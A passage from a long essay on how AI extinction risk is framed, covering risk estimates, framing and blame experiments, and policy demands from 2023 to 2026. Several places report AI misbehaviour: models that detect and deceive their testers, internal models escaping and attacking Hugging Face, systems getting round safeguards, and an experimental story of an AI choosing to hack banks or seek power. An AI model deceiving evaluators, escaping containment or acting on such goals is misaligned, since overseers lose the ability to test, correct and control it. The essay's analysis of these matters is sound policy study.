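Hubinger's number is arguably not the kind these rules were written for. The operator of a chemical plant can count how often valves fail, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", but Hinton's own similar figure is also a guess. Even so, a sceptic has to discount the estimate heavily before the risk falls well below the limit. Suppose you think there is only a 1 percent chance that Hubinger is right, and no danger at all if he is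 wrong. Your estimate of the risk is then about one in 10,000 a year, which is still at the limit. You would have to be more than 99 percent sure he was wrong to get comfortably below it. Newport may be that sure, but few people who have studied the subject are.

A company might also object that the 10 percent covers the whole industry. If five companies contributed equally, each would be responsible for about 21 times the public limit.

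British rules require the operator of a dangerous plant to demonstrate that it has controlled the risks. Häggström wants the same for AI, and argues that the tests companies run before releasing a model can't prove this. No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet. A model that can deceive its testers might hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it won't. And the company has to run the model internally to test it, which may itself be dangerous. Coxon's experience supports the worry about deception. He told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of working with them.

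The first atomic test, in 1945, is a precedent for going ahead anyway. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely but ended their report by calling for more work, and the test took place. Häggström notices similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably not yet" able to copy itself and gather resources and that the risks needed further research. In both cases the people in charge turned out to be right. But the physicists' calculations suggested that the test was safe, while Hubinger's estimate suggests the opposite about AI.

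### Who gains from the warning

All these calculations take the warnings seriously, which some critics think is a mistake. In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a reply to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They had written the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string likely words together without understanding them. They said the powerful digital minds the letter described were imaginary. The real harms, they wrote, were already happening as companies exploited workers, took people's data, spread synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. They insisted that the builders, not the machines, are accountable, and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they train their models on.

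Their reply also accuses companies of wronging people who never agreed to it, but the wrongs it describes don't involve extinction. They feared that the accusation of risking extinction would crowd out these smaller ones. A company that might one day build a godlike AI sounds more impressive, and less guilty, than one that underpays the people who label its data. Psychologists have since tested whether talk of doom distracts people from the smaller harms. The quarrel was already bitter before the letter. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Aaronson's remark in 2022 that the people who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety "despise each other".

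The science writer Philip Ball made a similar case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026 after Coxon's resignation. He was dismayed that a junior researcher could set off a political scramble, and that hardly anyone had asked where the claims came from. Journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years encouraging the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has also presented technical progress as inevitable, like a law of nature. The myth makes it seem natural that what these men build would be dangerous. He thinks the real argument against the warnings is about framing rather than probabilities.

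Ball is right that building a thing doesn't make someone an expert on its effects. Hubinger knows a lot about how models behave in tests, but much less about how governments, armies and markets would respond to one that escaped. But if the probability is 10 percent, it matters far more than who chose the words. Ball also says that the industry imposed the extinction story, yet his own examples of people who told it earlier include Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who weren't selling AI. In 1960, Norbert Wiener was already warning about machines that people couldn't stop.

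The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call warnings of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic (transcript on openparliament.ca). Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, believes that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He thought the companies' leaders were desperate, because they could see that they were a few years from building something that scared them. They wanted somebody to step in and defuse the race, he thought, but didn't believe anybody could. Krueger thought somebody could, and suggested cutting off the supply of computer chips.

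The concerns are too old for the companies to have invented them. The companies may still make use of them, and Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. He was also critical of the industry, listing its motives as the belief that someone else would do it, the desire for "tons of money" and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity.

Critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen name two ways a company could profit from frightening people. Investors might pay more for a technology powerful enough to end the world, and governments might pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Both were possible in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the warnings also expose a company to blame in a way that ordinary advertising doesn't. A company accused of endangering people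 normally denies the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades, because admitting that it knew makes its position worse. Anybody who wanted to show that Anthropic understood the risk it was taking could use Hubinger's post as evidence.

Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. If he had wanted to profit by raising the company's value, he would have waited until November. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could have been sincere and mistaken. It is weak evidence about the motives of colleagues who agreed with him and kept their jobs.

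Builders who stay can say that their warnings are sincere, but this strengthens the charge of recklessness, because it means they know what they are risking. If the warnings are insincere, they have misled the public about their own products. Their only good remaining answer is that the world is safer with them in the race than out of it, and each of them needs more evidence for that than a low opinion of their competitors. Coxon decided he could no longer give that answer and left, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

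## What experiments show about framing, blame and support for policy

People on every side of this argument assume that word choice matters, for example that talk of aliens makes AI's builders seem less to blame. Researchers test such assumptions by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of a story and comparing their answers. They have done this with stories about crime, oil spills, computer-made art and hacked bank accounts, but only occasionally with stories about human extinction.

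### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students in California how an invented city called Addison should reduce crime. All the students saw the same crime figures, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Among those who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested social reforms such as better schools. A separate group of 28 people, asked about a real beast or a real virus, all wanted to catch the beast, or to trace the virus and stop it spreading. The metaphor therefore seems to have influenced which remedies the students suggested for crime.

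The difference was about as large when the two reports differed by a single word. Of 253 people online, 71 percent favoured enforcement after reading "beast" and 54 percent after "virus". The researchers then asked which city institution people would investigate. Forty percent chose the police or prisons after "beast" and 22 percent after "virus", but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. Readers apparently use an early metaphor to interpret what follows. Few seem to notice its effect, as only 3 percent of the students named it as the most influential part of the report. If arguments about AI work the same way, a speaker who opens with "alien" could change which remedies people prefer without their knowing it.

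In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) report four similar experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. Preferences moved towards enforcement after people read about crime, whichever word the report used. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans. Three experiments had only about 250 people each and would probably have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, and its averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

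Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the policy options differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. After reclassifying that option as reform, the researchers found that people in the largest of the four experiments were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement after "beast" than after "virus", as were 526 new participants.

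Reclassifying answers after a disappointing result is risky because a researcher who tries enough classifications will eventually find one that gives the desired result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky justified theirs with a separate survey, and they also ran a new test in which 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. Of those who read "beast", 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read "virus". The researchers reported that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 times in 100, but that figure came from testing whether more than half of all choices fitted the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives about 8 times in 100, which is weaker evidence.

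The metaphor probably has a small effect. The gap of 7.6 points is about 0.15 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. In the same test, Republicans were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols, although the researchers had written in 2011 that a metaphor could make more difference than party.

### Harm that somebody caused

People may also judge a harm differently depending on whether humans or nature caused it. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments. People thought the same outcome, such as a number of birds killed by an oil spill, was worse when humans had caused it. They also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The feelings a hazard aroused explained how bad people thought its results were. Rudski and colleagues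 also found that people judge man-made hazards more harshly, according to *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*.

Siegrist and Sütterlin consider this a bias, since the same number of birds die either way. The reaction is more reasonable for a danger that hasn't happened yet, because persuasion can stop people from causing harm but can't stop an earthquake. For AI, their result suggests that the suicide, replacement and recklessness framings should make a catastrophe seem worse than a comparison with pandemics does. The alien framing is harder to classify, because an alien is neither human nor a blind force like the weather, and these experiments included nothing similar.

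There may also be little room for extinction to seem worse. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 83 percent of a British sample of 257 people ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. But participants generally didn't see extinction as uniquely bad, because for them the deaths of 80 percent of people already accounted for most of the badness. A speaker who relies on the generations who would never be born, as Jonathan Schell did, can't assume that listeners already count them.

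### The artist and the programmer

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500, and announced that it was not the product of a human mind. The money went to Obvious, a group of Paris artists, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code they had apparently reused with small changes.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told about 320 people a story about AI-generated art. One group read that the AI was a tool in an artist's hands, and the other that it was an artist acting for itself. People who read about an AI artist gave the AI more responsibility and the human artist less. They also gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Each of these shifts was between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided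 $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, those who had read about an AI artist also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one.

In the argument about AI catastrophe, the technologist corresponds roughly to a company such as OpenAI, and the artist to its customer. If the result carries over, calling AI an alien mind could increase the blame on the company, whereas critics of the alien framing expect it to reduce that blame.

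This evidence is limited. The story about the AI artist used more human-like language and also had the AI do more by itself, so Epstein and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered. The participants came from one website where people do small paid tasks. A dispute over a painting is also very different from extinction, although half the participants in an earlier experiment by the same researchers read that the art had broken copyright law. In that experiment, the link between seeing the AI as human-like and holding it responsible was stronger when something had gone wrong.

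### Extinction in the headlines

Emily Bender and other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI companies do now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with opening passages about AI catastrophes. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, read about benefits, or read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

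The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it by 0.18 points. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't recur in June with a larger sample. People thought present harms were more likely than extinction, regardless of what they had read.

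This is good evidence that readers can worry about both. But critics also worry about legislators, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. A committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on underpaid data workers, however much its members care about them. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so their experiments can't show whether warnings about extinction divert time and money from other harms.

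### An AI that chooses to rob a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments on blame, whereas Hoes and Gilardi asked about worry. British and American participants read about an AI that hacks bank accounts after talking to a user. In one experiment, 162 people each read one of three versions of the story and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

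| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it decided to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and hacked to pay for it | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the method. Having the AI choose the goal too made no further difference, although people who fear a loss of control worry most about an AI that seeks power by itself. The version in which the AI chose only the method is very close to Geoffrey Hinton's example of the harmful subgoal.

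People still held humans to a higher standard. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25.

They also added the AI's developer to the stories. In one story, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, it never ran the tests. The first developer was reckless and the second at most negligent, but participants judged them about equally responsible. However, the user asked for a crime in the first story and only for money in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Adding a developer reduced the blame on the user but hardly changed the blame on the AI.

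Blame for the user who had innocently asked for money also fell, from 50 to 28, when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. Adding another party, whether a company or a piece of software, reduced blame for the user each time. Blame for the AI changed much less.

These experiments had only about 50 to 80 people per story, and nobody in the stories died. The stories also differed in what the AI did, since deciding to hack is a different act from following orders. The experiments suggest that people will blame an AI more if they believe it chooses its own methods, but they don't show that people will blame it more because a speaker calls it an alien.

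### Changing only the words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent test of wording alone. The researchers edited articles about language models or recommendation systems to describe the AI in more or less human-like terms. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading several such pages, 718 Americans ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

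The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues found that their data fitted no effect better than an effect for nearly every question, including those about the responsibility of all three parties and people's fear of losing control of AI. For language models alone, the results on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive.

Another 97 people read unedited articles warning of AI catastrophe. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But the data again favoured no change in how responsible they held users or developers. A warning can apparently make people more worried about AI without making them blame the company that builds it. (Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and some of the questions had changed in between.)

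This looks inconsistent with the results on the AI artist. One explanation is that Epstein and colleagues described what a particular AI did and then asked who was responsible for it, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the language of general articles and then asked about unrelated mishaps. If so, blame depends more on what people think the machine did than on the speaker's vocabulary. The sample may also have been too small. With about 360 people in each group, Hou and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect as small as that of "beast" and "virus" in 2015.

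Describing AI in human-like language suggests that it thinks much as we do, whereas calling it an "alien" suggests that it thinks in a way we don't recognise. People might be friendly to the first idea and frightened by the second.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors divided fault among a victim, a user, the company that deployed an AI system and the AI itself, then divided it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company answers for its machine, its share should rise to 55 percent when the AI is removed. The paper calls a departure from this "blame leakage", though it doesn't insist that the company ought to take all of the AI's share. A juror who spread the 15 percent in proportion to the other shares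 would assign the company about 47 percent, and the user and the victim would also receive more of the fault. Someone who blames an alien mind for a disaster therefore may or may not transfer that blame to its maker when the AI can't be held at fault.

### What moves voters

Several groups have looked for warnings that persuade the public, but their evidence is weaker. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people as part of an advocacy project. They argue that stories of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the project, reports that warnings about jobs and children did best. Even a campaign that tests its messages honestly is looking for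 those that get a reaction, and a message can get a strong reaction without describing the greatest danger.

Arguments about extinction can persuade people who choose to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk that AI would wipe out or disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people new to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered them. But the audience was already alarmed, and the report compares people only with their own earlier answers. It can't separate the effect of a phrase such as "grown, not crafted" from the effect of the rest of the event.

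People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily treat it as urgent either. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is unfair to some of them, since a voter who can name only two issues may put rent and medical bills ahead of a danger that seems distant or that nobody seems able to prevent.

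The consultancy Engagious has tried combining the two kinds of warning. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The argument for safety guardrails that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophes, beginning with ones that humans cause. This order is plausible, and it fits the finding that an early frame affects how people take in what comes later. But without random assignment, the focus groups can't show whether the order mattered or just the mention of children.

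### A test of alien against suicide

No published experiment appears to have compared suicide wording with alien wording directly. The studies above vary the hazard, the machine's behaviour or how human it sounds, and none of them varies both what people call the machine and whom they name as its maker. A researcher could do that with four versions of one sentence, naming an invented company so that opinions of a real one don't interfere:

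| | A company makes it | Humanity makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | "Larkmoor is building an alien mind that could kill us all." | "Humanity is building an alien mind that could kill us all." |
| Product | "Larkmoor is building a product that could kill us all." | "Humanity is building a product that could kill us all." |

The sentence would come first, because the beast and virus metaphors had no effect when placed at the end, and the rest of the text would be the same for everyone. The sentences about humanity express the central claim of the suicide framing, that the killer and the victim are the same. The word "suicide" should be left for a later test, because it also suggests despair and intention, which would make any difference in responses hard to interpret.

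Participants would rate how much blame the company's leaders, its staff, governments, the public and the AI each deserve. They would then divide 100 points of blame among the humans alone, to show which of them receive the blame that would otherwise fall on the AI. To measure urgency, the researcher would ask how soon governments should act and where AI ranks among other issues, since the poll of voters shows that belief in a risk and the priority people give it can differ widely. Participants would also choose among a treaty, a liability law, a ban, more research on controlling AI, and no action. A separate group should first judge which framing each policy suits, to avoid another dispute like the one about neighbourhood watch. The policies should appear in random order, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people favour options at the top and bottom of a list.

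The effects are likely to be small, so the number of participants matters. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.1 standard deviations. On a question that splits people evenly, that is a difference of about five percentage points. If each group has *n* people, random variation in the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By the usual conventions, a researcher accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or about 2.80, standard errors. Solving 0.1 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) gives

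*n* = 2 × (2.80 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

To compare "alien" with "product", the researcher can combine the two versions that use each word, so 785 people for each of the four versions are enough, or 3,140 in total. The same people can be used to compare the company with humanity. Comparing any two individual versions, such as the alien that humanity builds and the product that Larkmoor builds, requires 1,570 people per version, or 6,280 in total.

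More participants are needed to test the most interesting question, which is whether naming the company increases blame more when the machine is described as an alien than when it is described as a product. It might, because a product obviously has a maker, whereas an alien doesn't. The test compares two differences, and each of the four averages adds random variation, so the standard error becomes √(4/*n*), where *n* is the number of people per version. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between the two differences takes about 3,140 people per version, or 12,560 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their three experiments.

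## What speakers asked for and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing alien and suicide wording, but the public record allows a rougher test. Since 2023, people who warn about AI have asked for specific laws, treaties and bans. If a framing determined the remedy, people who picture the danger the same way should have asked for much the same thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most drastic demand, in the same 2023 TIME essay in which he compared a superintelligence to an alien civilisation. In the text reposted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to track every GPU sold, and to cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be "willing to destroy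 a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium.

The cap would have to fall over time because engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow systems that once needed eight times the limit. Governments would have to cut the cap to an eighth to keep the original limit on ability. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, proposes the same kind of falling cap, a commission to monitor compliance and a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and none of its core components involves bombing.

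Yudkowsky's readers argued mostly about the airstrikes. Vice's *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. A commenter on another repost of the essay pointed out that he would attack countries whether or not they had signed the treaty. In a separate discussion, a reader thought that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk from AI was about 1 percent, and that nearly everyone would support them if it was 50 percent or more.

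An example with invented numbers supports that last reader. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills five billion people, or 500 million on average. If the data centre has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, destroying it saves 80 million on average, far fewer than the 500 million. At 50 percent, it saves four billion. The expected deaths are equal at 6.25 percent, or at about 31 percent if the country could rebuild and the strike removed only a fifth of the risk. The decision still depends on this probability, though calling the machine an alien civilisation may make a high one easier to believe.

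### Prohibition, pacing and containment

Max Tegmark, who calls the contest to build AGI a suicide race, wanted national safety standards and then an international moratorium, but he didn't ask the United States to stop competing. In his reply to the proposed AGI Manhattan Project, he recommended "tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence, and promised it would reinforce American leadership for generations.

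In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, organised a statement against superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 early signatures. According to CyberScoop, the signatories wanted "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the fear of losing control, and the second addresses Olle Häggström's complaint that AI developers, like a taxi driver who never asked the passengers, are acting without the public's consent.

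A ban on superintelligence is harder to enforce than a cap on computing power. An inspector can count a company's chips, but nobody can reliably tell before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent. Two people could therefore sign the statement and disagree about whether it forbids anything companies are doing this year.

That vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. If the organisers had named a culprit or an enforcer, they might have lost some of these people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, attracted a similar mixture of supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress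 of Christian Leaders.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the suicide framing without the word "suicide", and the employees blamed the pressure rather than any person. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

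Two months later, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' warnings, others wanted to restrain the companies directly. In his first essay, Cal Newport endorsed a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next. He gave up on persuading the companies because he considered their staff "far too weird" to act reasonably. In a second essay, he stressed that slowing the two companies would not affect most AI research, since programs for studying proteins or driving cars have little to do with language models.

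The columnist Parmy Olson also blamed the companies, but wanted one of them, Anthropic, to halt some of its research voluntarily. Dario Amodei had said on television that he agreed with Coxon, and had published an essay proposing that AI companies slow their most advanced research. His most concrete suggestion was that outside auditors should work inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, replied that someone who really agreed with Coxon would halt research on AI that builds its own successors. She cited the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on some gene-splicing experiments. The biologists resumed most of that work once they had agreed on safeguards, but unlike Anthropic, they had no investors waiting to buy their shares.

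The scientists who wrote in October 2026 had a narrower concern. They were responding to incidents such as July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 418 others signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which made three recommendations:

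- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of hacking should contain them securely at once, and should begin by disconnecting them from the internet.
- A new international body should set standards for containing and aligning models that do need internet access, and should keep a record of failures.
- Organisations must report every security incident in which containment fails, and the reports should eventually become public.

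One of the signatories, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that they wrote the letter after talking to people who work on AI and people who work on security. Another group of scientists had already asked in September 2024 for national authorities to deal with AI incidents and, in the long term, an international body, according to Fortune (2024).

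| Speaker | Main framing | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Alien | Builders who don't know how to make AI care about people | Worldwide halt, falling cap on computing power, force against violators |
| Tegmark, 2023 to 2026 | Suicide, later also replacement | Competition at first, later the people who promote AGI | National limits, then a moratorium; safety standards; tool AI |
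| Statement of October 2025 | None of the five | Nobody named | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| AI company staff, July 2026 | Suicide | Competitive pressure | International tools for slowing down together |
| Newport, September 2026 | Recklessness | Anthropic and OpenAI | Boycott or legislation against particular companies; other research continues |
| Olson, September 2026 | Recklessness | Amodei and other company leaders | The companies halt research on self-improving AI |
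| Hinton, October 2026 | Alien | "We", who are creating the aliens | Slow down, adapt, and contain dangerous models |
| The 420 scientists, October 2026 | Recklessness, mildly | Organisations with poor security | Isolation, an international body, public reports of failures |

### The same picture and different demands

The speakers who describe a race want the rivals to stop or slow down together. That makes sense if each side would stop once it trusted the other to stop, as in the stag hunt. The speakers who describe recklessness want somebody to restrain the companies, but they disagree about whether that should be customers, legislators, scientists or the companies themselves.

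Some of this match follows from how the categories are defined. Anyone listed under recklessness has already blamed a company, so it isn't surprising that they want to restrain one. The table also covers only a few prominent people.

The alien framing is a better test because an alien doesn't imply a builder or a remedy. The framing predicts very little about which remedy a speaker will propose. The remedy is a worldwide halt in Yudkowsky's version, adaptation and better containment in Hinton's, and hurrying to build a friendly superintelligence in the 2014 forum thread. People can also argue for defences without mentioning aliens. In August 2026, OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies sought more protection against hackers in a letter titled "A call for collective action on cyber defense", as Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*.

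Several speakers also change framing without changing their demands. Constantin reports that Hinton, in his interview about "alien beings", said "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over. He also signed a letter in which scientists offered two ways to see the summer's attacks, as evidence that models need better aims or as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and concluded that both problems needed work. Stuart Russell told the story of the aliens' email and, in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), called it "utterly reckless" to make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe. He wanted regulation both times. Newport uses the demon framing only to mock it, accusing the companies of trying to summon "a digital God".

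Beliefs about the danger explain more than the wording does. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the recent incidents engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The researchers partly agree, since they call for stronger security. But LeCun rejects the idea that the incidents point to an existential risk, and he didn't sign their statement.

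What speakers ask for also depends on their beliefs about rivals. Coxon, Amodei and Olson all take seriously the possibility of AI killing everyone, and all three think a company could be making it more likely. Coxon resigned, Olson wants the company to stop, and Amodei wants it to continue with auditors. Olson attributes Amodei's position to a belief, common in Silicon Valley, that superintelligence is inevitable and so the "good guys" must get there first.

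### Governments choose the word "control"

On 21 September 2026, political leaders from about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" means the most advanced. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list published by Finland's president didn't include the United States, China or Britain.

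The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including compulsory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region access expertise. They asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of ability.

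The leaders mentioned no aliens, demons, suicide or extinction. They described the summer's incidents as AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real-world systems, but didn't say who had been running the AI. Three weeks later, the scientists described the same kind of incident and wrote that organisations had disclosed failures by "their" models in environments that weren't secure enough. The leaders assigned duties to the companies without accusing anyone, which may be why so many leaders could sign.

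Maas's survey of metaphors describes an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people use a broad phrase to support a common policy without settling their deeper disagreements. "Control" works well as such a phrase. People who fear an alien mind, a successor, or Sam Altman can all demand that humans stay in control of AI while putting off deciding which humans they mean.

Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's head of policy, welcomed the leaders' call. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), he also asked countries to press companies to limit research on self-improving AI until it was safe, and to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He insisted that governments must not build a "liability shield" for the companies. Amodei and Altman had just offered to let inspectors test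 their systems on site, and a government might be tempted to protect a company from lawsuits once it had passed. Brakel called the contest a "race-to-replace", combining the language of replacement with demands for a treaty between rivals and liability for companies. A few days earlier, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), his colleague Anthony Aguirre had similarly welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation required practical solutions.

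Other governments did less, or proposed something different. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which Reuters said had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued in October that voluntary commitments weren't enough. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the union's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate how companies test and release models.

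The names of proposed institutions also imply comparisons. Maas points out that people who model an AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization or CERN bring in assumptions about which problems need solving and whether governments can solve them. The atomic agency model suggests a body that sends inspectors, and the CERN model suggests one where scientists share a machine. The name of Solomon's proposed body resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators but can't make binding rules for them.

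### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

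- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
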